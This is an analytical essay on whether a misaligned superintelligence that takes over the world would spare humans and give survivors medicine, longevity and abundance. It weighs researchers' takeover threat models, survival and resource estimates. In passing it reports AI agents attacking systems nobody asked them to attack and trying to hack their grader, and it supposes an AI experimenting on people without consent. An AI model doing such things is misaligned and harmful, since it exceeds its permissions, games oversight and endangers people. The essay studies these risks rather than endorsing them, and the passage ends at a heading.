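# Whether a misaligned AI that spares humans would give them medicine, longevity and abundance

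## What would it mean for a misaligned AI to spare people, and what would they hope to receive?

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, including science and strategy. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), also includes social skills and general wisdom. That definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was smart in only one narrow domain. People who want a superintelligence soon tend to say it could cure diseases, slow or reverse ageing, and make everyone richer. People who fear it worry most about misalignment.

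A misaligned AI is one whose aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Small cases already exist. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. A misaligned superintelligence might go further and take control of the world.

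Most of the debate over that outcome is about whether anyone would survive it. Some researchers think a large part of humanity might. Far fewer have asked what the survivors' lives would be like, and in particular whether they would get the cures and wealth that made superintelligence attractive.

### What counts as a takeover

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through payment or trade with humans under deals that the AIs largely keep. The definition requires that no human group controls the AIs, so it excludes a coup by a general using obedient AIs. It also excludes a world where digital copies of human minds hold an appreciable share of power.

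Under the clause about deals, an AI that won its position by promising cures and then delivered them would not count as having taken over. The hard case is an AI that took power and owes people nothing. "Survivors" are people alive today who are still alive after such a takeover. "Provision" means the AI supplies survivors with medicine, life extension or material wealth, or lets them produce these things themselves.

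### Would people survive?

Greenblatt argues that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, in which AIs rapidly build factories, power plants and computers on Earth and then in space. That expansion could boil the oceans or use up the biosphere for energy and materials. But sparing people would take very little of such an AI's resources, so even a motive that makes up a tiny part of its goals might be enough. Training might leave the AI with a trace of concern for people, or other powerful beings who care about humans might reward it for keeping them alive.

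Critics dispute two parts of this argument. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, doubts that people would be harmless. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it, and points out that people left to themselves could build other AIs. A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes gives only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even slightly. The reader argues that developers skilled enough to instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. In the reader's view, any concern that slipped through would more likely be badly distorted, and might lead an AI to fill computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work all day.

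Greenblatt bases his numbers on separate estimates for three causes of death, which he then combines. For industrial expansion, he estimates about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that a small motive fails at 20%, because the AI might be so impatient that it would lose a great deal by waiting a month, several AIs might be racing one another and unable to coordinate, or an AI might never act on such a minor goal. Together these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to keep people alive. A 30% chance of a much larger motive, above one part in a thousand, raises the odds of survival a little.

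| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Share of people expected to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | about 25% | about 15% | about 30% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing | about 8% | about 4% | no figure |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | no figure | about 5% | about 25% |
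| All three combined | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

In the bottom row, extinction accounts for 25 points of the expected deaths. In the 75% of cases where humanity avoids extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points. His figures therefore imply that something over five billion people survive on average in those cases. But he thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people, with more deaths if the AIs are weaker and need violence to be sure of winning.

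A reply to his post gives a much higher figure. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects that either few people or nearly everyone would die. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or finish them off. Societies under attack also tend to hold up until their defences fail, then collapse suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, in which most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between. He adds that a rogue AI may not be as coolly rational as cost arguments assume, because today's models tend to defy people when lapsing into something like delusion or self-conscious malice.

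Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says this comes to about 89% expected deaths conditional on takeover. He doesn't show the calculation, but you get the same number if half of people die in the middle band and every outcome with under 1% dead counts as no takeover: (29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89. If that is how he got it, the 89% excludes any takeover that spares nearly everyone, and it is hard to compare with Greenblatt's 50% because the two figures partly measure different things.

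None of these numbers is based on measurement. Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort" and very speculative, and Levin describes his as a brief sketch. They mainly disagree about whether people would still be dangerous to an AI that had already won. Levin's argument about resistance is most persuasive if the AI's lead is narrow, and much weaker if the AI disarmed everyone before the first factory went up.

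### What people hope to get from advanced AI

The fullest account of the benefits is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the technology behind mRNA vaccines, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Biologists make about one such discovery a year. He thinks AI could raise that rate at least tenfold and so deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could arrive in a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and experiments have to be run in sequence.

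His list for that decade includes prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a cut of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease (though perhaps not repair of existing damage), and cures for most mental illness. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150. From there people might reach "escape velocity", where medicine extends their lives faster than they age, although he says biology may not permit it.

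In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the stronger claim that superintelligence could produce cures for all diseases and rejuvenation therapies that return the old and sick to youthful vigour. Delay matters, he argues, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. In November 2026 he was still speaking of average life expectancies of 1,200 to 1,400 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026).

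Amodei still says AI could bring great benefits, but he has changed his mind about how fast to develop it. In September 2026, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and create "a world of abundance", and in the same essay he called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for a slower pace but again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because the benefits are so great.

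Amodei is more guarded about wealth than about medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects extremely rapid growth but thinks the difficulty will be sharing it, since AI may also replace much human labour. If that replacement is permanent, he suggests long-term income support funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. After a takeover, no government could collect those taxes. The growth might still happen, but ordinary people would no longer share in it the way he expects.

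The medical promises also don't cover what would happen to people who survived under an AI that had no intention of serving them. Amodei's essay describes a world where everything goes right, and where it mentions unaligned AI, it leaves the subject to the discussion of risk. In Bostrom's basic model, failure immediately kills everyone.

### Five possible fates

Writing on survival and writing on benefits together suggest five broad fates for survivors, though no author has drawn up a standard list. They range from the one with the least medicine to the one that most changes what a human life is.

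Medical care could become worse than it is today. Treatment depends on power grids, drug factories and shipping, and a takeover could wreck all of them even if the AI bore patients no ill will. Levin notes that in a pandemic deaths can jump more than tenfold once hospitals overflow and factories close. A person with type 1 diabetes would die soon after the insulin ran out. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very small motive to spare people might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere outside, and the shelter might not have a clinic.

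Medicine could also stay at its present level. Hospitals, or some equivalent run by the AI, would keep working, but nothing new would reach patients. The AI might keep its science to itself and deny people the laboratories and computers to do their own. Death rates would then stay about the same. If four billion people survived a takeover, with the same mix of ages as today, roughly 85,000 of them would die each day, half of Bostrom's figure.

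A third possibility is cures without an end to ageing. Survivors would get much of what is on Amodei's list, and few would die of cancer or infection, but their bodies would still wear out. Bostrom considers a similar case in a variant of his model, where people gain 20 years of life instead of many centuries.

Radical life extension would go further, with treatment that stops or reverses ageing so that people could live for centuries or longer. Amodei's lifespan of 150 falls short of this, but his escape velocity would reach it. The difference between this fate and the frozen one is far larger than the difference between any other two fates on the list that leave people in their own bodies, so it matters a great deal whether an AI that tolerates people would also treat their ageing.

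Last, survivors might live as uploads, which are working copies of people's minds that run on computers. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably more than a decade away, even with powerful AI. An AI might still favour it because uploads could take fewer resources to maintain than bodies. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival if the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, and as death otherwise.

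Better health on this scale need not come with more wealth. An AI could keep people young for centuries in a small enclosure, or leave them farmland and factories but share no medicine. Greenblatt notes that people might also survive in conditions as bad as death or worse, and those outcomes do not belong on the scale.

### Why an estimate of survival is not an estimate of provision

Greenblatt's three causes of death are all ways in which a takeover kills people. If a woman of fifty survives the takeover and dies twenty years later of a cancer that the AI could easily have cured, he would still count her as a survivor. His estimate of 50% would be the same even if every survivor died of old age at the ages people do today.

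The chance that someone alive today receives a given treatment after a takeover is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of getting the treatment if they survive. With Greenblatt's figure for survival, the result could be anywhere from zero to about 50%. He gives no estimate in his notes of the chance that survivors get treatment, and it can't be inferred from the chance of survival because it depends on why people survived. An AI that cared strongly about humans would probably give them medical treatment as well as spare them. But Greenblatt also mentions reasons for survival that involve little or no concern for humans. Some AIs might not want a fast industrial expansion, and others might hold back from killing for a while to keep human allies. People who survived for those reasons would have no particular reason to expect medical treatment.

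In a comment on Greenblatt's notes, the sceptical reader imagines an AI that spares people and gives them almost nothing. This AI loses 1 unit of value for each human it kills. It gains 1,000 units from a star it uses itself and 10 from a star it gives to humans. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion units, far more than the solar system is worth to it, so it lets them live and accepts some delay to its expansion. It gives them no stars, because each one would lose it 990 units. The reader supposes that people would get whatever keeps them "alive and plausibly happy". They may get even less if the AI loses value only by killing people and not by letting them die, because it would then have no reason to treat any patient, however few resources the treatment took.

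## What would it take, and cost, for a superintelligence to provide these things?

Curing diseases one at a time would not give people centuries of life. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved everyone's risk would give a 68-year-old the prospects of a 60-year-old today, and would add about eight years to a typical life. Halving the risk again would add about eight more. To go much further, medicine would have to stop the doubling, which is what researchers mean by treating ageing itself.

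Bostrom gets his life expectancy of 1,400 years by assuming that the risk of death stops rising with age. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries have a yearly risk of death between 0.05% and 0.08%, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If the risk stayed at about 0.07% for life, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. The estimate applies only if ageing is completely defeated, and it doesn't measure how likely that is.

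### What stopping ageing would require

Biologists have already slowed ageing in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, describes several ways to do this. Silencing one gene in the insulin pathway nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. Researchers have also lengthened animals' lives by clearing out senescent cells, which have stopped working and inflame the cells around them. Another technique, reprogramming, returns an adult cell towards a younger state, using the same technology that makes cloning possible. Amodei adds that some drugs increase rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%. He doubts that humans are at any theoretical limit, because some turtles live for 200 years.

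Success in worms and rats doesn't mean the same methods would work in people. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* is sceptical of every prominent proposal, partly because the body's systems are so interdependent that slowing ageing is likely to do serious harm elsewhere. Reprogramming, for example, has to make a cell younger without going so far that it loses its specialised type, which can start a tumour. A treatment would have to strike that balance in trillions of cells of many types. This is a very hard engineering problem, but no known law of nature rules out a solution.

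### The demographers' case against very long lives

The best-known sceptic is S. Jay Olshansky, who teaches public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In 1990 he judged it highly unlikely that average life expectancy would ever pass 85. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that he and his colleagues later checked that forecast against deaths from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, plus the United States and Hong Kong, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed in almost all of them. Even in Hong Kong, whose people live longest, the team expects only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. Olshansky compares treating the diseases of old age to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, in which moles pop up faster the longer you play.

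His team concluded that radical life extension is implausible unless new technologies address ageing itself. By "radical" they mean gaining about three years of life expectancy per decade, as happened in the twentieth century, which is far less than the centuries of extra life that Bostrom discusses.

José Andrade of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research and two colleagues reached a similar result for 23 rich countries (Max Planck Society, *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly*, 2025). None of their six forecasting methods predicted that any group born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average. Most of the rapid gains of the early twentieth century came from saving infants and children, and so few children now die in these countries that saving more of them can't produce such gains again.

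Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, largely because fewer children died. Doubling it again would require keeping 90-year-olds alive. This difference weakens Amodei's argument that the earlier doubling makes a lifespan of 150 "on trend." He grants that the treatments would be different, but without the trend his case depends entirely on how much faster AI could make discoveries.

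A Harvard biologist interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* points out that the demographers' evidence, past death rates, shows how long bodies last with current medicine but can't show whether a new kind of medicine would extend life beyond that. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, many experts in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, but then treatment of heart disease improved dramatically. Olshansky's conclusion is conditional on nobody learning to treat ageing, which a superintelligence might do.

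### Which steps intelligence can speed up

Amodei thinks AI could make major biological discoveries ten times as fast, for several reasons. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. And because most discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of AIs could pursue hundreds at once. Amodei has in mind an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and controlling laboratory robots, whereas he thinks sceptics mistakenly picture a tool that only analyses data.

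The waiting is harder to remove. Experiments on animals can take months, and those on people often take years. Ageing is close to the worst case, because the obvious way to test a treatment is to give it to people and see how long they live. Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker, a measurement that would quickly show whether someone is ageing more slowly. The biomarker would have to track ageing itself, since a drug could improve a test result without extending anyone's life.

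Trials can be much quicker when a treatment works well. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need large trials to distinguish the benefit from chance. Detecting a benefit ten times as large takes roughly a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough.

A misaligned AI might go even faster. Amodei counts laws and the duty not to harm people among the limits on progress, and he expects an aligned AI to respect them. An AI that ignored those constraints could test thousands of treatments at once on people without their consent, though it would still have to wait for their bodies to respond.

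AI has not yet shown that it can shorten the whole process. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Some dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. One earlier AI candidate failed in the first phase of trials and another in the second. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Axios reporters Primack and Rychlewski (2026) warn against treating rhetoric as a substitute for results.

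The tracker also gives typical figures for all drugs, however people discovered them:

| Stage | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | several months | about 70% |
| Phase 2: signs that it works | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| Phase 3: large comparison | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying these shares together shows that only about 6 or 7 drugs in 100 get through all three phases. A superintelligence could help most by choosing better candidates, because researchers now spend years on drugs that fail. The record of 2026 AI models is weak evidence of how well a superintelligence would choose, but better evidence of how long it takes to test a candidate once it has been chosen.

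The first treatment wouldn't have to stop ageing. In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) recounts a debate in which the biologist David Sinclair expected medicine to add perhaps 30% to human lifespan, and the bioethicist Leon Kass replied that modest successes often lead to much larger ones. De Grey agreed with Kass. If an early therapy gives a 70-year-old 15 more healthy years, researchers have 15 years to find the next one. Under this argument, people who are already very old or ill are in the most danger. At today's death rate, 300 to 600 million people in a population of eight billion would die during a wait of five to ten years.

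### Would an AI with no interest in medicine know the biology?

An AI that did not care about patients might still be an expert on the human body when it took over, because its developers would have trained it to be one. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, notes that AI companies advertise their future systems as a way to cure cancer and ageing. He sees this as a warning, because he thinks only a relentless AI could solve such hard problems. The same training would give the AI much of the science that survivors need.

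Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that a superintelligence would be short of matter and computing power, but not of technology. It would probably invent nearly everything physics allows long before it finished colonising the reachable universe. Anyone it spared could then live as well as their allotment of matter permitted.

Nesov's argument is persuasive for a span of thousands of years but less so for the first ten. An AI can build factories and rockets without knowing why human arteries stiffen. Amodei lists missing data among the things intelligence can't make up for, and much of the data on human ageing can only be collected from human bodies. An AI uninterested in people would probably have powerful general methods, such as accurate simulation of molecules, but no finished treatment for ageing, so somebody would still have to run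 a research programme on people for their benefit.

### The cost of keeping people alive while industry expands

A superintelligence would have to spend resources on four things: keeping people alive while AIs industrialise Earth, doing the research, making and delivering treatments, and supporting people through much longer lives. Writers on AI takeover have focused mostly on the industrial expansion, because human survival depends on how it is done.

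Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks that keeping people's bodies alive would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Protecting Earth's environment as well would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

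Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives a similar range in a reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He too expects the delay to be closer to a month than a year.

Delay reduces the resources available, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A spacecraft leaving today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within about 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion.

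At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, well within Christiano's range. It would take five years of delay to lose one billionth, and less than two days to lose one trillionth.

This conversion from time to resources is much better supported than the estimate of a month. Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano shows how he arrived at that figure, and the true delay depends on how quickly an AI could move its most destructive industry off Earth or build shelters for billions of people. But even a ten-year delay would lose only one part in 500 million of the resources.

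Impatience would increase the AI's loss far more. The calculation assumes that an AI values a galaxy the same no matter when it gets it. Bostrom uses 3% a year as a medium rate at which people discount future benefits. At that rate, an AI would lose about 0.25% of everything it valued by waiting a month, over a hundred million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt mentions impatience as an exception to his argument, and given these numbers, even mild impatience would probably be enough to overturn the claim that an AI would give up very little to provide for people.

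Christiano points out that a few days' delay hardly affects what AIs gain as a group, but one AI could gain a much larger share by moving a few days before its rivals. He considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI that had to protect people during such a race could lose most of what it hoped to win.

The two-day delay in the estimate for uploads leaves no time to invent brain scanning, and Amodei expects uploading to take more than a decade even with powerful AI. An AI could save time by preserving everyone's brains and reading them later. A suggestion in the discussion under Nesov's essay is to digitise everybody at the outset, then run them as uploads or rebuild their bodies when it is more convenient. That would take few resources, but Greenblatt would count it as killing anyone who would reject the procedure on reflection.

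### The cost of research and treatment

The research would use almost none of the Sun's power. None of these authors calculates the amount, so the following estimates are original and rough. Suppose an AI ran its biology programme on 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. That is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's output. The laboratories could also operate during the expansion, so the research needn't delay it.

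Delivering advanced medicine to everyone looks expensive by human standards. In CAR-T therapy, one of today's most elaborate treatments, doctors remove a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack a cancer and put them back. It costs about $400,000 per patient in the United States. If a treatment for ageing cost as much, giving it to eight billion people would take $3,200 trillion, or nearly 30 years of the world's economic output. However, the Sun gives off as much energy in about 50 microseconds as humanity uses in 30 years.

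The burden on the AI therefore depends heavily on when it provides treatment. Once it was collecting even a small part of the Sun's power, treating everyone would take a negligible share of its resources. Just after a takeover, it might still rely on human power stations and drug factories, and treating everyone would use capacity it could put toward its own growth. Bostrom notes that new medicines need time to reach the whole world even after trials end. There could be years when treatments existed but couldn't be made in large enough quantities for all the survivors.

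### The cost of a comfortable life

Yudkowsky considers an AI that builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. He doesn't think an AI would give up even that much without a reason, but his figures can be used to calculate how much more energy abundance would require.

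The calculation below is original and uses round numbers. It allows 10 kilowatts per person for all purposes, including industry and transport. That is about what an average American uses today and roughly four times the world average.

| Use of power | Total, in terawatts | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the sunlight that reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion human bodies | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005% |
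| Humanity's energy use today | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01% |
| 10 kilowatts each for eight billion people | 80 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.05% |
| 1 megawatt each for eight billion people | 8,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5% |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100% |

Supplying everyone with as much energy as Americans use would take about one two-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. If the AI lets that sunlight keep reaching Earth, providing abundance would take almost no additional resources, and people could collect the power themselves with solar panels.

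The comparison is less favourable if the AI destroys the biosphere and keeps people in shelters. Crops turn only about 1% of the light they receive into food, so lamps to grow one person's food might use the full 10 kilowatts. A comfortable life could then take at least twice as much energy as a bare one. An AI could save energy by withholding the comforts, although even 20 kilowatts for every person would total less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

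Guarding people would also take few resources, according to a reader of Soares's post, who estimates that several superintelligent AI police per human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them. Both could be right, since killing people might take even fewer resources than guarding them.

The shares in the table refer to one star. Greenblatt and Christiano compare costs with everything the AIs could ever reach, which includes at least 10²¹ stars. Earth's sunlight is less than one part in 10³⁰ of that total, and only the delay to the expansion is large enough to matter. Yudkowsky's fraction matters more to an AI that still has only one star.

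An AI might also want the Sun's material. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. It cites physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical limit, under which a computer's maximum speed depends on its total energy, nearly all of which is in the form of mass. If an AI wanted to build computers that approach this limit, leaving the Sun intact could mean giving up most of the nearby matter.

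A superintelligence could still take the Sun apart and light Earth with lamps. Replacing all of Earth's sunlight would require fusing about 280 kilograms of hydrogen per second. Over a billion years, that would use roughly four trillionths of the Sun's mass, or a few times more if the lamps were inefficient. Earth would no longer have a Sun to orbit, but the lamps could travel with it.

### What happens when people live for 1,400 years

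These estimates assume eight billion people, but the population would grow if people stopped dying of old age. If the number of births each year stays constant, a population eventually settles at that number multiplied by the average lifespan. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued and people lived for 1,400 years on average, the population would reach about 20 billion after a century and nearly 100 billion after a thousand years, and would eventually settle at around 180 billion.

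At 10 kilowatts each, 180 billion people would need about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so energy would not be the main difficulty. Space would be a tighter limit, since even spread over all of Earth's land, including Antarctica and the deserts, they would live almost as densely as the people of Bangladesh do now. Heat could also become a problem, because if their power came from reactors rather than sunlight that already falls on Earth, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

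The figure of 180 billion depends on couples having about two children each over lives of fourteen centuries. If they had three, each generation would be 50% larger than the last, and the population would keep growing. If people instead kept having children at today's yearly rate, about 16 births per thousand people, the population would grow by about 1.5% a year, allowing for a few deaths. After about 500 years, people using 10 kilowatts each would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after about 1,900 years they would need the Sun's entire output.

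Giving people more stars would only postpone the shortage. Territory that expands at the speed of light grows with the cube of time, and an exponentially growing population would eventually outgrow it. So an AI would need relatively few resources to support the people alive at takeover, or a population that limited its births. Committing to support all their descendants indefinitely could eventually require vast resources, and an AI might see that as a reason to restrict treatment.

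Nesov thinks that a small share of cosmic resources would eventually limit how long people can live, however good their medicine is. Long after the last stars have burned out, usable energy will run short everywhere. A civilisation with a tiny share would then have to shrink or come to an end, and its members' lives would end with it.

A stable population would take a very long time to reach that limit. A trillionth of the Sun's mass in hydrogen, about 1% of the hydrogen in Earth's oceans, could supply eight billion people with 10 kilowatts each for around 500 billion years. The AI would face an end too. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that eternal life for material beings is implausible in any universe. Nesov expects that growing into minds as powerful as the AI would take far more matter than people with a small allotment would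 have, so people who wanted to do this would reach their limit much sooner.

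## Would a weak motive to spare people extend to their health?

A superintelligence could provide medical care to every survivor with a tiny share of its resources, but it would still need a reason to do so. Most of the reasons researchers give for an AI sparing people are weak motives, which make up a tiny part of what the AI wants. Weak motives are common in everyday life and often lead only to restraint. For example, someone who leaves a spider alone in the bathroom doesn't usually worry about its health.

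### Nesov's case that an AI that spares people would also treat them

Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the fullest argument that a weak motive to spare people would extend to their health. He expects people to survive with a tiny share of the universe and no chance of ever running it, but "without restrictions on quality of life achievable with relatively meager resources". That quality of life would easily include good medicine.

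His argument explicitly assumes that the AI endorses human welfare at least slightly. He thinks this could come from training on human writing, or from developers' partly successful attempts to give the AI good values. He compares the AI to people dealing with a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out or suffer if keeping them alive and well took almost no resources and was completely safe.

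Human hospitals do badly when they lack doctors, drugs or good ideas. Nesov expects a superintelligence to lack only matter and computing power, so once it had set some of these aside for people, it would save almost nothing by running a hospital badly. He thinks looking after people, and protecting the rest of the world from them, would take only a fraction of their allotment.

The AI would also gain nothing by treating people badly. Animals on factory farms suffer as a side effect of a process that gets something useful out of them, but a superintelligence would have no such use for people. So Nesov sees no reason it wouldn't look after people as well as the allotment permits, except that it might leave them some problems to solve for themselves.

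A rough calculation supports him. Keeping everyone alive might delay the AI's expansion by a month. The energy needed to treat them is negligible compared with that delay, so the extra burden depends mostly on whether treatment delays the expansion further. Another day, which seems generous for work that could go on alongside the expansion, would add about 3%. An AI that values health at all would therefore spare people but refuse to treat them because of the extra burden only in a narrow range of cases, where it would wait 30 days but not 31.

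One reader of Nesov's essay objects that this outcome is fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. But the range between those limits is wide. The lower limit is about one part in 60 billion of what the AI could reach, which is what it would lose by delaying a month. If one part in a thousand counts as a real share of power, the upper limit is 60 million times the lower one, and an AI anywhere in between could keep everyone healthy and powerless.

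Soares also doubts that people would survive in a backward state, but his reason is that he expects them to die. Under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gives a low probability to humanity staying confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". A reader replied that an AI could spare people the low technology with few resources too.

Extending people's lives also requires a motive that lasts. Nesov argues that AIs able to keep their values from drifting would preserve even a minimal concern for people indefinitely. An AI whose values drifted might give a patient a treatment that needs renewing every ten years, then stop caring about people before the first renewal.

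### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano defends Nesov's premise, or something close to it, in his reply to Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he says people would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they're fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's wants to be messy too, which leaves many ways for it to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could accept putting the chance of this at 50%, but not at 10%.

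He means concern for the preferences of weaker beings that already exist. Someone who cared about a cow in this way would try to work out what the cow wants, and avoid doing anything it would find crazy if it understood. That is promising for medicine, because sick people nearly always want to get better. Greenblatt also finds this kind of concern natural. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI would have enough of it to keep people alive, though he relies even more on the prospect that outsiders would compensate the AI for doing so.

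Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment. Human kindness may depend on peculiarities of how humans evolved. Christiano answers that humans are one example of an intelligent species that is kind, and that developers train AIs to seem kind, whereas human evolution involved no such deliberate training. A single example shows that slight kindness can arise, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

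Christiano's examples also give more reason to expect that an AI would let humans survive than that it would give them medicine. Someone who respects a god they don't believe in might lower their voice in the temple, but they probably won't pay to mend the roof. People who care slightly about something often just avoid damaging it, and an AI could care that much about humans without curing anyone.

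### From caring slightly to doing something

An AI might care slightly about people and still spend nothing on them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. This shopper buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but still choose an extra galaxy over keeping the people.

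The AI could eventually reach at least 10²¹ stars, so if waiting a month lost it one part in 60 billion of them, it would lose at least 17 billion stars, or about two for every person alive. An AI that valued each person at less than two stars would not wait a month to save everyone. The sceptical reader's imaginary AI, which values a star as much as a thousand human lives, would wait about 20 minutes at most.

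Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however large the absolute amount. He says that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged wouldn't have this reluctance.

This dispute matters less for medicine than for survival. Giving everyone 10 kilowatts of power would take about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that valued each person at a thousandth of a star would have ample reason to provide it. Such an AI wouldn't delay its expansion by a month for people's sake. But if people survived for another reason, perhaps because the AI was in no hurry to expand, it might look after them well.

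In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of fulfilling very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, partly because arranging anything takes effort. A shipping company, for example, might prefer not to disturb a colony of seabirds but never look into it. Greenblatt thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better. He considers it plausible but unlikely that they would want to keep people alive and never get around to it. Levin is less confident that a rogue AI would act on such calculations at all.

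Medicine is easier to neglect than survival, because it requires research on human bodies and then lifelong care. People might get better medical care if the AI moved them into shelters than if it left Earth alone and expanded elsewhere. It would already be managing air, food and sewage in the shelters, so medicine would be a small addition, whereas on Earth it would have to set up care from nothing.

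### The billionaire who won't give you $77

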